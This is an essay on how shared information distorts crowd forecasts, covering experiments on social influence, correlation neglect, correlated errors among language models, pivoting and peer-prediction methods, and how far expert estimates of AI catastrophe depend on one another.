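In the networks with equal links, the spread of estimates fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group's mean fell by 10%, and that of its median by 12%. Among people who saw no other estimates, individual error fell by only 3%, and the group's error didn't change significantly.

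In DeGroot's model, a group whose members all have the same influence should settle on the average of their original estimates, so the mean shouldn't improve. It improved here because people whose first estimates were more accurate tended to revise them less. Suppose the truth is 100, Ida guesses 95 and Jon guesses 155. Ida gives her own guess 80% of the weight and moves to 107, while Jon weights both guesses equally and moves to 125. Their average falls from 125 to 116. In the experiment, the correlation between the size of a person's initial error and the size of their revision was 0.41, or 0.25 after controlling for the distance between their first estimate and the estimates they saw. Groups in which this relationship was stronger improved more.

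The networks with one central person behaved much like Rosa and her newsletter readers. They showed no reliable improvement overall, because the result depended on the central person's first estimate. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when that estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled it away.

Becker argues from simulations that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation for the conflicting results. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of influence depends on how the first estimates are distributed. If a few enormous guesses dominate the average, giving extra weight to one randomly chosen person usually improves it, because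 that person probably didn't make one of those guesses. The extra weight usually makes the average worse if the estimates are spread more evenly.

One high estimate can also skew the average of small probabilities, even though no probability can exceed 100%. If four people give an event 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 30%, their average is 7.9%, nearly all of it from the 30% estimate.

These studies measured accuracy and spread, not calibration. Unlike most forecasters, the people in Becker and colleagues' groups all looked at the same picture, so nobody had private evidence that could get lost. A group of forecasters can lose more when a member who has read a leaked draft of a treaty defers to the rest.

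### Counting one source several times

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people correct for a shared source when they know exactly how it affects what they see. Their participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but noisy estimate. Half the participants saw these four numbers. The others saw A's number and three messages, each giving the average of A's number and one other computer's. Before starting, everyone had to pass a test on how the messages were produced.

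In one task, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75. The second group of participants saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could work out the original estimates, because each number after the first was the average of computer A's 12 and another computer's estimate. Averaging the four numbers they saw gives 9.88, because A's 12 is part of all of them. This gives A a weight of five eighths and each other computer one eighth, the same as the final weights of Rosa and her three readers.

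The median answer was 8 among people who saw the original estimates and 9.1 among those who saw the messages. The two groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, always in the direction expected from double counting. In the version with ordinary stakes, double counting cost participants about €2.70 each, nearly half of what people typically earned for accuracy.

Enke and Zimmermann also calculated how much each person neglected the correlation. A score of 0 means the person fully corrected for A's repeated estimate, and 1 means the person treated all the messages as independent. The table gives the median scores from their online appendix for four versions of the task, each with 47 participants.

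| Version | Median neglect |
|---|---|
| Four computers, three averaged messages | 0.68 |
| The same, with triple the stakes | 0.65 |
| Two computers, one averaged message | 0.00 |
| Two computers, three messages | 0.25 |

Most people either corrected almost fully or hardly at all, a split the medians don't show. Those with better school grades and reasoning scores corrected more. Tripling the stakes made people spend longer on the tasks but didn't improve their answers, which suggests that laziness was not the main problem. When people faced both the original estimates and the averaged messages in the same session, the vast majority answered correctly, so most could do the arithmetic once they had noticed the problem.

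Neglecting the correlation moved people's estimates too far toward A's, but it didn't make them too high or too low on average, since A was as likely to err high as low. In probability forecasts, the same mistake would count one likelihood ratio several times, which causes overconfidence. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured distance from the best estimate, not calibration. It may also understate the problem outside the laboratory, where forecasters seldom have a diagram of who has read what.

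#### Confidence from agreement

Agreement also affects how sure people feel. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009), participants estimated the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt, then saw three advisers' opinions and could revise their estimates. They also rated their confidence and bet on their own accuracy. The researchers drew the advisers' opinions either independently or interdependently, and the interdependent opinions tended to agree.

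Yaniv and colleagues found that people made more accurate judgments with independent opinions but felt more confident with dependent ones. They felt more confident because they took consistency as a sign of accuracy and ignored where it came from. Three independent advisers who disagree look unreliable, although their errors partly cancel out. Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*, a blog post about the study, concludes that people fail to realise how little they learn in an echo chamber.

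Knowing that independent sources make a consensus more believable may not help people much. In four other experiments, people were as confident in a conclusion that several sources had drawn from a single primary source as in one that rested on several independent primary sources, even immediately after saying that the independent consensus was more believable.

If shared sources cause overconfidence, we would expect higher confidence with lower accuracy. But these experiments measured confidence with ratings, not probabilities, and someone who moves from "unsure" to "fairly sure" could have been underconfident to begin with. The experiments therefore show the direction of the change but not whether people ended up miscalibrated.

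### Forecasting platforms

On Estimize, a website where users forecast companies' earnings, the consensus forecast was more accurate when users couldn't see each other's forecasts. Da and Huang (2020, *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*) tracked what users viewed before forecasting. Users who viewed more public information, including other people's forecasts, gave less weight to their own private information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate because it included less of their private information.

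Users who look at more information may also differ from other users in other ways, so Da and Huang ran experiments with Estimize that hid information for randomly selected stocks and users. The consensus was more accurate when forecasts were independent, and in November 2015 Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts from people who hadn't yet made their own. The experiments are stronger evidence than the laboratory studies that a group can lose information when its members see each other's forecasts, because the users had done real research and were predicting real events. But they concern the accuracy of point forecasts, and hiding forecasts could improve the consensus without making anyone better calibrated.

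#### Little sign of herding on Metaculus

Metaculus users seem to have copied each other less than the site's scoring system gave them reason to. On resolved yes-or-no questions with a horizon of less than a year, forecasts didn't bunch together as more people joined, which they should have done if latecomers mostly copied the community's median forecast. The middle half of the forecasts spanned an average of 19 percentage points when a question had two forecasters, 22 points when it had four and 21 points when it had 32. The median also kept moving, by an average of 7 points between the sixteenth forecaster and the thirty-second.

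Accuracy improved slowly as the number of forecasters grew. Across 626 questions, each doubling was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.026 lower to 0.002 higher. Most of the improvement seemed to come from the first ten or so forecasters.

This evidence rules out only some kinds of herding. If a constant share of users copied the median from the start, the forecasts would be closer together than they should be, but the spread wouldn't shrink as the crowd grew. Users chose the exact median unusually often, even allowing for their preference for multiples of five, which is some sign of such copying. The spread also can't be used to tell whether users had read the same news. The data measure spread and accuracy on short-range questions, not on questions with horizons of more than a year, on which Metaculus's forecasts had been poorly calibrated.

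#### How much weight people give a machine

People can also defer too little. In three studies of calorie estimates, Yaniv et al. (2012) "blindfolded" some participants, showing them other people's opinions without letting them form their own first. These participants were more accurate than those who could start from their own opinion, but they were less confident and did not know they were more accurate.

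Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, estimated how far people deferred on SAGE, a platform that combined human and machine forecasts. For eight months, volunteers forecast quantities such as exchange rates. Some saw a statistical model's forecast and some saw only past data. Abeliuk and colleagues assumed that someone who saw the model's forecast would report

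α × own prior forecast + (1 − α) × machine forecast

Nobody recorded what these users would have predicted without seeing the machine's forecast, so the researchers estimated it from the forecasts of users who hadn't seen one. The average α was 0.86, which means users gave the machine's forecast an average weight of only 14%.

The variance of the forecasts supports this figure. If everyone moves part of the way towards the same number, the variance should be multiplied by α². Access to the machine's forecasts reduced the average variance from 0.073 to 0.052, which implies an α of about 0.84.

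The more skilled half of the users gave the machine more weight than the less skilled half and were better at recognising when it would be useful. Both groups, especially the less skilled, followed it more readily when it confirmed what they already believed. In the researchers' simulations, this habit reduced accuracy when the machine's forecasts were poor but did little harm when they were good, since a good forecast that agrees with a person's own is usually right.

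It isn't obvious that a weight of 14% was too low, even though Abeliuk and colleagues describe the performance of people and machines on the platform as comparable. Two sources deserve equal weight if they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, but the quality of the machine's forecasts varied a lot between questions. In the simulations, relying on the machine more would have helped on some questions and hurt on others, with the harm somewhat larger. The results don't show whether users distrusted the machine or trusted themselves, and the researchers measured weights and Brier scores but did not measure calibration separately.

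### Traders who start from public forecasts

Forecasters who have read the published estimates can still add to them. Kalshi runs daily markets on the next day's high temperature in several American cities, and its traders can read every public weather forecast before they bet. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compared the markets with six public forecasts in seven cities, using 7,590 city-day pairs. Each contract covers a range of temperatures, and Crosier used the prices to calculate the average temperature that traders expected.

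At the end of the first hour of trading, the market's root-mean-square error was 2.44°F, about 10% lower than the 2.70°F error of the best public forecast, the National Weather Service's National Blend of Models. The market had a similar lead the next morning. It did best in places where forecasting was hard, such as Chicago and Philadelphia, where cold fronts can arrive earlier or later than expected. In Miami, where the weather changes less from day to day, its advantage was small or absent.

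Traders could beat the best single forecast by combining several public ones, so beating it doesn't prove that they know anything new. Crosier built the best weighted combination of all six forecasts, updating the weights every day from past results. The market's error was only 3.1% lower than the combination's after the first hour and 4.3% lower on the evening before. By the final morning the difference was 3.0%, which was only weakly significant.

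Most of the market's 10% advantage was therefore available to anyone who combined the public forecasts well. Traders added the remaining 3% to 4%, but it might not come from private data. They may have interpreted the public forecasts better than a weighted average can, for example by learning when each one tends to fail. In Ned Hall's terms, that would be analyst expertise rather than database expertise. Traders may also have watched live temperature readings. One of the six public forecasts uses such readings, and when Crosier dropped it from the combination, the market's lead on the final morning rose to 6.4%.

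Crosier also examined whether the market follows the National Blend. If traders mostly copied it, prices should jump whenever a new version appears. In Chicago, when the Blend's forecast changed by 1°F, the market moved by only about 0.02°F around the time of publication. Market prices usually reflected new information before the Blend did. Across all the cities, the Blend moved 0.063°F towards the market after a typical disagreement between the two, while a typical revision of the Blend moved the market by 0.016°F.

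This is evidence about accuracy, and the same market may still be badly calibrated. Le found that Kalshi's weather prices were too extreme in the last two days before resolution. Crosier tested the centre of the market's distribution and Le tested its probabilities, so traders could predict tomorrow's temperature better than anyone else and still be too confident in their predictions.

### Language models as a common source

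Forecasters increasingly consult language models, and if different models make the same mistakes, people who consult different ones could still make correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Each model received only the question and its background description, and had to answer with a single number.

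The three models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, the formula for the effective number of experts gives about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro reports 1.3). Spiro concludes that the models act as a single oracle with some noise.

These models were already old when the paper appeared, and the result may not hold for newer ones that search for evidence before they answer. Newer models' errors could be less correlated if they find different articles, or more correlated if they all find the same published estimate. The figure also has a more basic problem that would affect the same measurement on any model.

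#### Why the correlation is too high

Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. Suppose two forecasters say 50% for every toss of a fair coin. Both have an error of −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated and neither has any evidence to share, but their errors have a correlation of 1 solely because the same coin tosses determine both.

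The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, whenever outcomes are uncertain. Suppose two forecasters are calibrated and their evidence is independent given the outcome. Let B₁ and B₂ be their Brier scores and b the base rate. Then

error correlation = √(B₁ × B₂) / [b(1 − b)]

To derive this, call the forecasts F and G and the outcome Y.

1. The variance of Y is b(1 − b). Because F is calibrated, its covariance with Y equals its own variance. The variance of the error F − Y is therefore Var(Y) − Var(F), which for a calibrated forecaster is the Brier score, B₁. Similarly, B₂ is Var(Y) − Var(G).
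2. The average value of F is higher when the event happens than when it doesn't, by Var(F)/Var(Y). For G the difference is Var(G)/Var(Y). Since the outcome is the only thing that links the two forecasts, their covariance is the product of these differences and Var(Y), or Var(F) × Var(G) / Var(Y).
3. The covariance between the two errors is Var(Y) − Var(F) − Var(G) plus the covariance from step 2. This simplifies to B₁ × B₂ / Var(Y). Dividing by the errors' standard deviations, √B₁ and √B₂, gives the formula.

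The table shows the result for pairs of equally good forecasters when half the events happen. In every row, the forecasters' evidence is entirely separate.

| Each forecaster says | Brier score | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Two sources who each say 70% or 30% based on separate evidence should count as two experts. When both say 70%, the correct combined forecast is 84%. An analyst who used the correlation between their errors, 0.84, as ρ would count them as 1.09 experts and forecast 72%.

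The three language models had Brier scores of 0.161, 0.182 and 0.183. Calibrated forecasters with these scores and entirely separate evidence would have an average error correlation of at least 0.70, not far below 0.77. This benchmark is rough because the models were not calibrated. On average, each model's probabilities were too high by between 7 and 14 percentage points.

The models probably still shared some evidence, since, as Spiro points out, they learned from much of the same text, and their developers trained them in similar ways. But a correlation of 0.77 doesn't measure how much they shared. A better measure would hold the outcome fixed, as the log odds correction requires.

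The same problem affects Spiro's comparison with people. Spiro cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between members of human crowds and concludes that the models' errors are several times more correlated. The comparison is fair only if the human figures also come from probabilities for yes-or-no events of similar difficulty. Calculating the error correlations between individual Metaculus users on the same 568 questions would show whether the models' errors are more correlated than people's.

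The answers may also have been in some of the models' training data, since many of the questions had resolved years earlier. Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right, and the average correlation barely changed, at 0.78. But this filter removes easy questions along with leaked ones. Because it removes only questions that the models got right, it also makes them look worse on the rest.

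#### Whether the models influenced people

Spiro also looked for signs that Metaculus users had started to follow language models. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Spiro compared the community's forecast just before that month with its forecast after 1 February 2023. The community had tended to move towards the models' answers, but this would have happened anyway if both tracked the truth, so Spiro adjusted for how far the community had moved towards the eventual outcome. After this adjustment, the community had closed only 2.3% of its distance to the models (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%).

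This isn't good evidence that there was no influence. If the true effect was 2.3%, a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting it, and Spiro estimates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. In addition, the community forecast is a median, so it might not move if only a minority of forecasters copied.

The timing also weakens the test. The later forecasts could date from as early as two months after ChatGPT's release, before any of the three models existed. Users who consulted a chatbot then would have used an earlier model, which may have given different answers.

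People's forecasts may also influence those of models. Metaculus forecasts from before ChatGPT's release and the models' later forecasts had similar biases across five subject areas, with a correlation of 0.87. In technology, both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 percentage points. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, someone who asks a model for a second opinion may get a version of opinions that people had already published. With only five subject areas, though, the correlation could be due to chance, and it was −0.28 on questions that resolved after ChatGPT's release.

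## Ways to separate shared from private information

Past errors are a poor guide to how much evidence forecasters share, and a new kind of question has none. Analysts can learn more by asking each forecaster for something beyond her own estimate, such as a guess at what the others will say or an account of where her estimate came from.

### Why averages overweight shared information

Suppose five people estimate the chance that a bent coin lands heads. They all watch the same 10 flips, eight of which are heads, and then each watches 10 more in private. Of the 50 private flips, 25 are heads. Nobody had a view about the coin beforehand, so each person reports the share of heads in the 20 flips she saw, and the estimates average 65%.

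Together, however, the five people saw 60 different flips, and 33 were heads, so the right answer is 55%. The average is too high because each shared flip affects all five estimates, while each private flip affects only one. This gives the shared flips half the weight in the average, although they are only a sixth of the group's evidence.

A bigger crowd doesn't help. If 100 people each watch ten private flips and half of those flips are heads, the average is still 65%, but the right answer is now 50.3%. Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, gives the expected error of the average as

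(1 − pw)(s − θ)

Here θ is the true value and s is the estimate that the shared information alone would support. p is the share of people who have private evidence, and w is the weight they give it. In the coin example p is 1, w is one half, s is 80% and θ is 50%, so the average is 15 points too high.

### Pivoting

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each person for an estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. The guess is useful because people know some of what the others have seen. A person whose private flips were half heads estimates 65%, but she knows that everyone else also saw eight heads in the first ten flips. She expects their private flips to be about 65% heads, so she guesses that their estimates will average 72.5%.

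If everyone in a large crowd has private evidence, three steps lead from the mean estimate, f, and the mean guess, g, to the true value.

1. Each person's estimate is (1 − w)s + w × her private signal. In a large crowd the private signals average θ, so f = (1 − w)s + wθ.
2. To guess the others' average, she has to predict their private signals, and her best prediction is her own estimate. Her guess is therefore (1 − w)s + w × her estimate, and the mean guess is g = (1 − w)s + wf.
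3. Subtracting gives f − g = w(θ − f), so θ = f + (f − g)/w.

In the large coin-watching crowd, f is 65%, g is 72.5% and w is one half, and the formula gives the correct 50%. If only a share p of the crowd has private evidence, the same reasoning gives f + (f − g)/(pw). *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) takes the same formula from Palley and Soll.

Suppose a crowd estimates how many countries will leave a treaty. Their estimates average 12, and their guesses of other people's estimates average 9. People expected others to give lower estimates than their own, which suggests that the private evidence supports a number higher than 12. If w is one half, the corrected value is 12 + 3/0.5 = 18. The shared information alone must then have supported an estimate of 6, because 12 is halfway between 6 and 18, and 9 is halfway between 6 and 12.

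Analysts rarely know w, and a wrong guess can cause a large error. In the treaty example, assuming w = 0.2 would give 27 countries. Palley and Soll's simplest version, the minimal pivot, sets w to 1, which makes the smallest correction the formula allows. It gives 2f − g, or 15 countries.

The formula also assumes a large crowd. With only five coin-watchers, its estimate of 50% leaves out the shared flips, which are a sixth of the evidence. Palley and Soll's full method estimates the shared and private parts separately (80% and 50% here) and weights each by the amount of evidence behind it. With ten shared flips and 50 private ones, the combined estimate is 55%.

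#### The three experiments

In their first experiment, Palley and Soll asked people to predict the number of heads in 100 flips of a biased coin, using 72 different coins. Everyone saw a common set of sample flips. In one setting everyone also saw private flips, in another only some people did, and in a third some people saw a second common set. The second experiment repeated the task with smaller groups and different incentives. In the third experiment, 49 people estimated the prices of ten groceries from pictures. On these coin and grocery tasks, the minimal pivot had 7% to 29% less error than the plain average.

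Palley and Soll found that both the estimates and the guesses in the first experiment were too close to 50%, perhaps because some participants assumed that coins are usually fair. A bias that moves both answers equally cancels out of f − g, so pivoting can't detect it. The minimal pivot therefore helped most with coins whose true chance of heads was near 50% and least with those near 0% or 100%. Extremizing has the opposite pattern, so pivoting may be a weak remedy for forecasts of rare events.

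#### A larger correction

Rilling argues for doubling the correction. The result, called the neutral pivot, is 3f − 2g. In the treaty example it is 18, the same as assuming that w is one half. In a large crowd, f − g equals pw times the average's error, so adding k(f − g) to the average leaves a fraction 1 − kpw of that error. With k = 2, this fraction lies between −1 and 1, so the pivot is never further from the truth than the average is. With k = 3, the fraction could be −2, which would double the error and reverse its direction.

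If p and w are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the neutral pivot is closer to the truth than the minimal pivot 94% of the time, but it still corrects too little 85% of the time. Rilling also found that, across twelve sets of experimental data, the best k in hindsight was above 2 in nine and above 5 in six.

The guarantee depends on accurate guesses. If people's guesses about the others are off by 1 on average, the neutral pivot moves by 2. The pivot can also produce impossible probabilities. If the estimates average 5% and the guesses average 10%, it gives −5%. Rilling replaces such results with 0%, but a forecaster should hardly ever treat an event as impossible. Pivoting in log odds would give 1.2% instead, although the derivation above doesn't justify this.

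The derivation assumes that private signals average out to the answer, which works for a coin's long-run chance of heads but not for a one-off event that either happens or doesn't. Suppose everyone in a large crowd starts from 50% and then says 70% or 30% on separate evidence. If the event is going to happen, 70% of them say 70%, so the estimates average 58%, while well-reasoned guesses of the crowd's average come to about 51%. The neutral pivot gives 71%, but someone who added up all the evidence would be almost certain that the event will happen. Pivoting moves the forecast in the right direction but not nearly far enough, which may help explain why the best k was often so large.

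#### Weighting people by their guesses

Palley and Satopää (2023), in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, weight each person's estimate using both the estimates and each person's guess of the crowd's average estimate. They choose weights that make the weighted average of the guesses match the actual average estimate, then apply those weights to the estimates.

Suppose the treaty crowd divides into three equal groups.

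| Group | Estimate | Guess at the others' average |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 5 |
| Middle | 12 | 9 |
| High | 20 | 13 |

The average estimate is 12. With a weight of one quarter on the middle group and three quarters on the high group, the weighted average of the guesses is also 12, and the weighted average of the estimates is 18. This works because each guess is (1 − w)s + w × the person's estimate, while the crowd's average is (1 − w)s + wθ. If the weighted guess equals the crowd's average, the weighted estimate must equal θ, so the analyst can find θ without knowing w.

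Peker's surprising overshoot method needs even less. By the same equations, a person's guess is above the crowd's average exactly when her estimate is above the truth. In the table, one third of the guesses are above 12, so one third of the estimates should be above the truth, which should therefore lie between 12 and 20. The method then picks a value with about one third of the crowd's estimates above it.

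Rilling compared these methods on the twelve datasets. The table shows the root-mean-square errors for the coins and groceries.

| Task | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot | Weighting by guesses | Surprising overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has private flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins, only some people do | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Coins, some people see the same extra flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
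| Grocery prices | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 8.3 |

The neutral pivot had a lower error than the plain average on all twelve datasets and the lowest error of any method on eight. On five sets of trivia questions, its error was 8% to 25% lower than the average's. The gains on trivia are harder to interpret, because Rilling didn't compare the pivot with an extremized average. If people's guesses about others' estimates are closer to 50% than their own estimates are, pivoting pushes the forecast towards 0% or 100%, and extremizing the average might have done as well.

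#### Paying people for the crowd's accuracy

Peker (2022) suggests a remedy that doesn't require guesses about others. Each person is paid for the accuracy of the crowd's average instead of their own forecast. Suppose five people see the same ten coin flips, eight of which are heads, and one of them, the expert, also sees ten private flips with five heads. The expert estimates a 65% chance of heads. If she reports 65% and the others report 80%, the average is 77%. She has to report 5% to bring the average down to 65%.

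In Peker's experiments, experts paid this way exaggerated, on average, in the direction of their private flips. This payment method improves the average forecast by making individual forecasts uncalibrated, so anyone who took the expert's 5% as her belief would be badly misled. A winner-take-all contest produced no significant exaggeration of this kind in small groups.

### The surprisingly popular rule

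Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, argue that voting favours shallow, widely shared information over specialised knowledge, and that adjusting for people's confidence doesn't reliably fix this. They instead ask people to predict how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted.

Suppose people vote on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is the state's largest city, so 65% say yes. Suppose also that 95% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that everyone knows both percentages and initially thinks there is a 70% chance that it is.

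| Vote | Share of voters | Their probability that it is the capital | Share of yes votes they predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 77% | 88% |
| No | 35% | 25% | 72.5% |

The majority is wrong, and so is the average probability of 59%. But people predict, on average, that 83% will vote yes, and only 65% do. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, and the rule picks it.

The rule works here because each person's prediction is an average of 95% and 65%, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. The average prediction must fall between the two figures, while the actual vote equals one of them. Whichever answer is true gets more votes than people expect. McCoy and Prelec (2017) explain in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* that an analyst who knew how people would vote in each possible world could see which world matched the actual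 vote. People's predictions supply the missing information about how they would have voted in the other worlds.

The rule requires people to treat their own answer as evidence about how others will vote. McCoy and Prelec cite psychological research showing that people who endorse an answer tend to think it is more common than other people do. The rule may not carry over to language models, since in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) it did worse than a majority vote at combining models' answers.

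The rule suits questions that some people can already answer. If nobody has good evidence about an event years away, a surprising number of votes for one side may reflect only a shared mistake. The rule also picks an answer without giving a probability, so its output can't be calibrated in the usual sense.

### Practices that need no formula

Da and Huang found that hiding the crowd's forecast on Estimize until each user had made her own improved the consensus. If a platform then reveals the crowd's forecast and allows revisions, it can use the first forecasts to measure what users knew separately and the revised ones as their best forecasts. But if users have all seen the same published estimate elsewhere, their first forecasts will still share that information.

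It helps to ask which sources each forecaster relied on, because a short list of sources can matter more than any refinement of their estimates. Suppose five forecasters all start from 1% and arrive at 5%. If their evidence is separate, combining it gives 97.5%. If three of them relied entirely on the same report, there are only three separate pieces of evidence, and the combined estimate is 59%. If all five relied entirely on that report, it is 5%.

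Even with a list of sources, forecasters' probabilities may not be enough to work out what they jointly know. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, give an example with three equally likely explanations, exactly one of which is true. One expert has ruled out the first and another has ruled out the second, so each gives the third a 50% chance, although their combined findings prove it.

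Showing the experts each other's numbers and asking again may not reveal whether they have the same information. Each can work out that the other has ruled out something, but not what. They stay at 50% if they assume they ruled out the same thing, and go to 100% if they assume they ruled out different things. In an intermediate case that Osipov and Osipov work out, the experts settle on 69%. If they had told each other what they knew, both would be certain.

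Osipov and Osipov cite a laboratory market in which traders tried to work out the order in which three genes activate each other. The market failed to combine the traders' evidence in half the cases when they kept it private, but the final price matched the correct probability every time when the evidence was public.

One proposal combines a play-money market with a chat where traders can post their evidence. A random draw settles the market as "yes" with a probability equal to the final price, so nobody has to wait for the true answer. But like reciprocal scoring, this can reward a mistake that everyone shares.

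### Disclosing deference

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that few people who give a date for advanced AI have worked it out themselves. Their views may all come from the same ten or so people, while everyone treats everyone else's view as independent. This would make people too confident, and groups of friends could converge on similar dates for no good reason. Bad deference is also harder to notice if nobody explains how they defer.

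A commenter on the post recalls asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they expected AI to reach a certain threshold soon. They said that smart people they trusted expected it. The commenter asked a couple of those trusted people and traced the forecast to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. Deferring to him had made the others accurate, but their forecasts were closer to one independent opinion than to a dozen.

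Some writers on AI forecasting want people to publish the views they reached without deferring, even if those views are wrong more often. They argue that when people constantly update on each other's views, they produce fewer new ideas and more information cascades, and end up with beliefs they can't justify as clearly as the people who first held them.

In a simple model, one expert publishes an estimate whose error has variance 0.5, and nine other forecasters each have their own evidence, which gives an estimate whose error has variance 1. All ten errors are independent. Each of the nine can copy the expert's estimate, combine it optimally with their own by giving the expert's two thirds of the weight, or publish only their own.

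| What the nine publish | Error variance of one of the nine | Error variance of the average of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's estimate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The best combination | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Their own view | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Someone who reads only one of the nine forecasts is better served by one that combines the forecaster's own view with the expert's estimate than by one formed without deference. Someone who averages the nine forecasts with the expert's estimate needs the nine to leave that estimate out. Forecasters can serve both readers by publishing both numbers, if they label each one clearly.

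One forecaster of AI timelines tries to avoid starting a cascade by publishing numbers close to the view they would hold without deferring to anyone, but admits that this view already draws on conversations with many people. Thinking for oneself doesn't fully remove shared errors, because the people around a forecaster influence which arguments she hears.

### When a guess about others passes for a forecast

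Labels matter because a person's own probability and her guess about other people's answers can look identical. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 to collect regular forecasts from more than 300 experts. For one question, the experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then estimated what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

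The experts had predicted what share of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, and their average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, then corrected its report after readers pointed out the mistake.

An expert's probability for an outcome can differ greatly from the vote share she should predict for it. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will choose it otherwise. She should predict a vote share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. An expert with the same view of the panel who predicted a 23% vote share would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. The probability and the predicted vote share are certain to be equal only if the expert expects the whole panel to choose correctly.

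The published answers can't be converted back into probabilities, because nobody asked the experts how reliable they thought the panel would be. Some may also have misread the question. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, said he had answered as if it asked for a probability. Even a probability would have been the chance that a scenario fits best out of three, not the chance that its details come true.

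The institute chose its wording so that it could count the panel's votes and score the predictions in 2030, even if people still disagree then about how fast AI has progressed. It could have kept that wording and also asked each expert for her own probability of each scenario.

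## How far estimates of AI catastrophe depend on one another

In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's estimate for 2100 was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The estimates for 2050 were 1% and 5%. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

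An expert's overall estimate also depends on how likely she thinks each scenario is. Suppose she accepts both medians for 2100 and considers only these two scenarios. If she gives rapid progress a 30% chance, her overall estimate is 4.4%. If new benchmark results persuade her to raise that chance to 60%, her estimate rises to 6.8%, although she has learned nothing about how dangerous AI is. Everyone who reacts to the results the same way will raise their estimates together.

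None of these estimates has been checked against an outcome, so their value as evidence depends partly on how many separate judgments they reflect. Forecasters of AI catastrophe clearly share sources, but they have also ignored each other's numbers to a surprising extent.

### Different events and dates

Estimates of AI risk often refer to different events. The panel's median expert also gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The threshold for a global catastrophe is far higher. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that perhaps nothing in recorded history would meet it, since Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades.

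Some forecasters estimate the chance of extinction, while others estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential but could leave many people alive. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists several earlier estimates and their definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord gave his estimate in a 2020 book, *The Precipice*, and Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave his in a report on AI systems that seek power. The table adds the October 2025 forecast on a Metaculus question by the user lbiii (2024).

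| Source | Event caused by AI | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | 5% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | Extinction | 2100 | 5% |
| Metaculus | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% |

Ord's estimate is twice Carlsmith's, but it covers about a hundred years and Carlsmith's covers about fifty. If the annual risk is constant, a 5% risk over fifty years is a 9.8% risk over a hundred, so the two estimates could reflect the same view.

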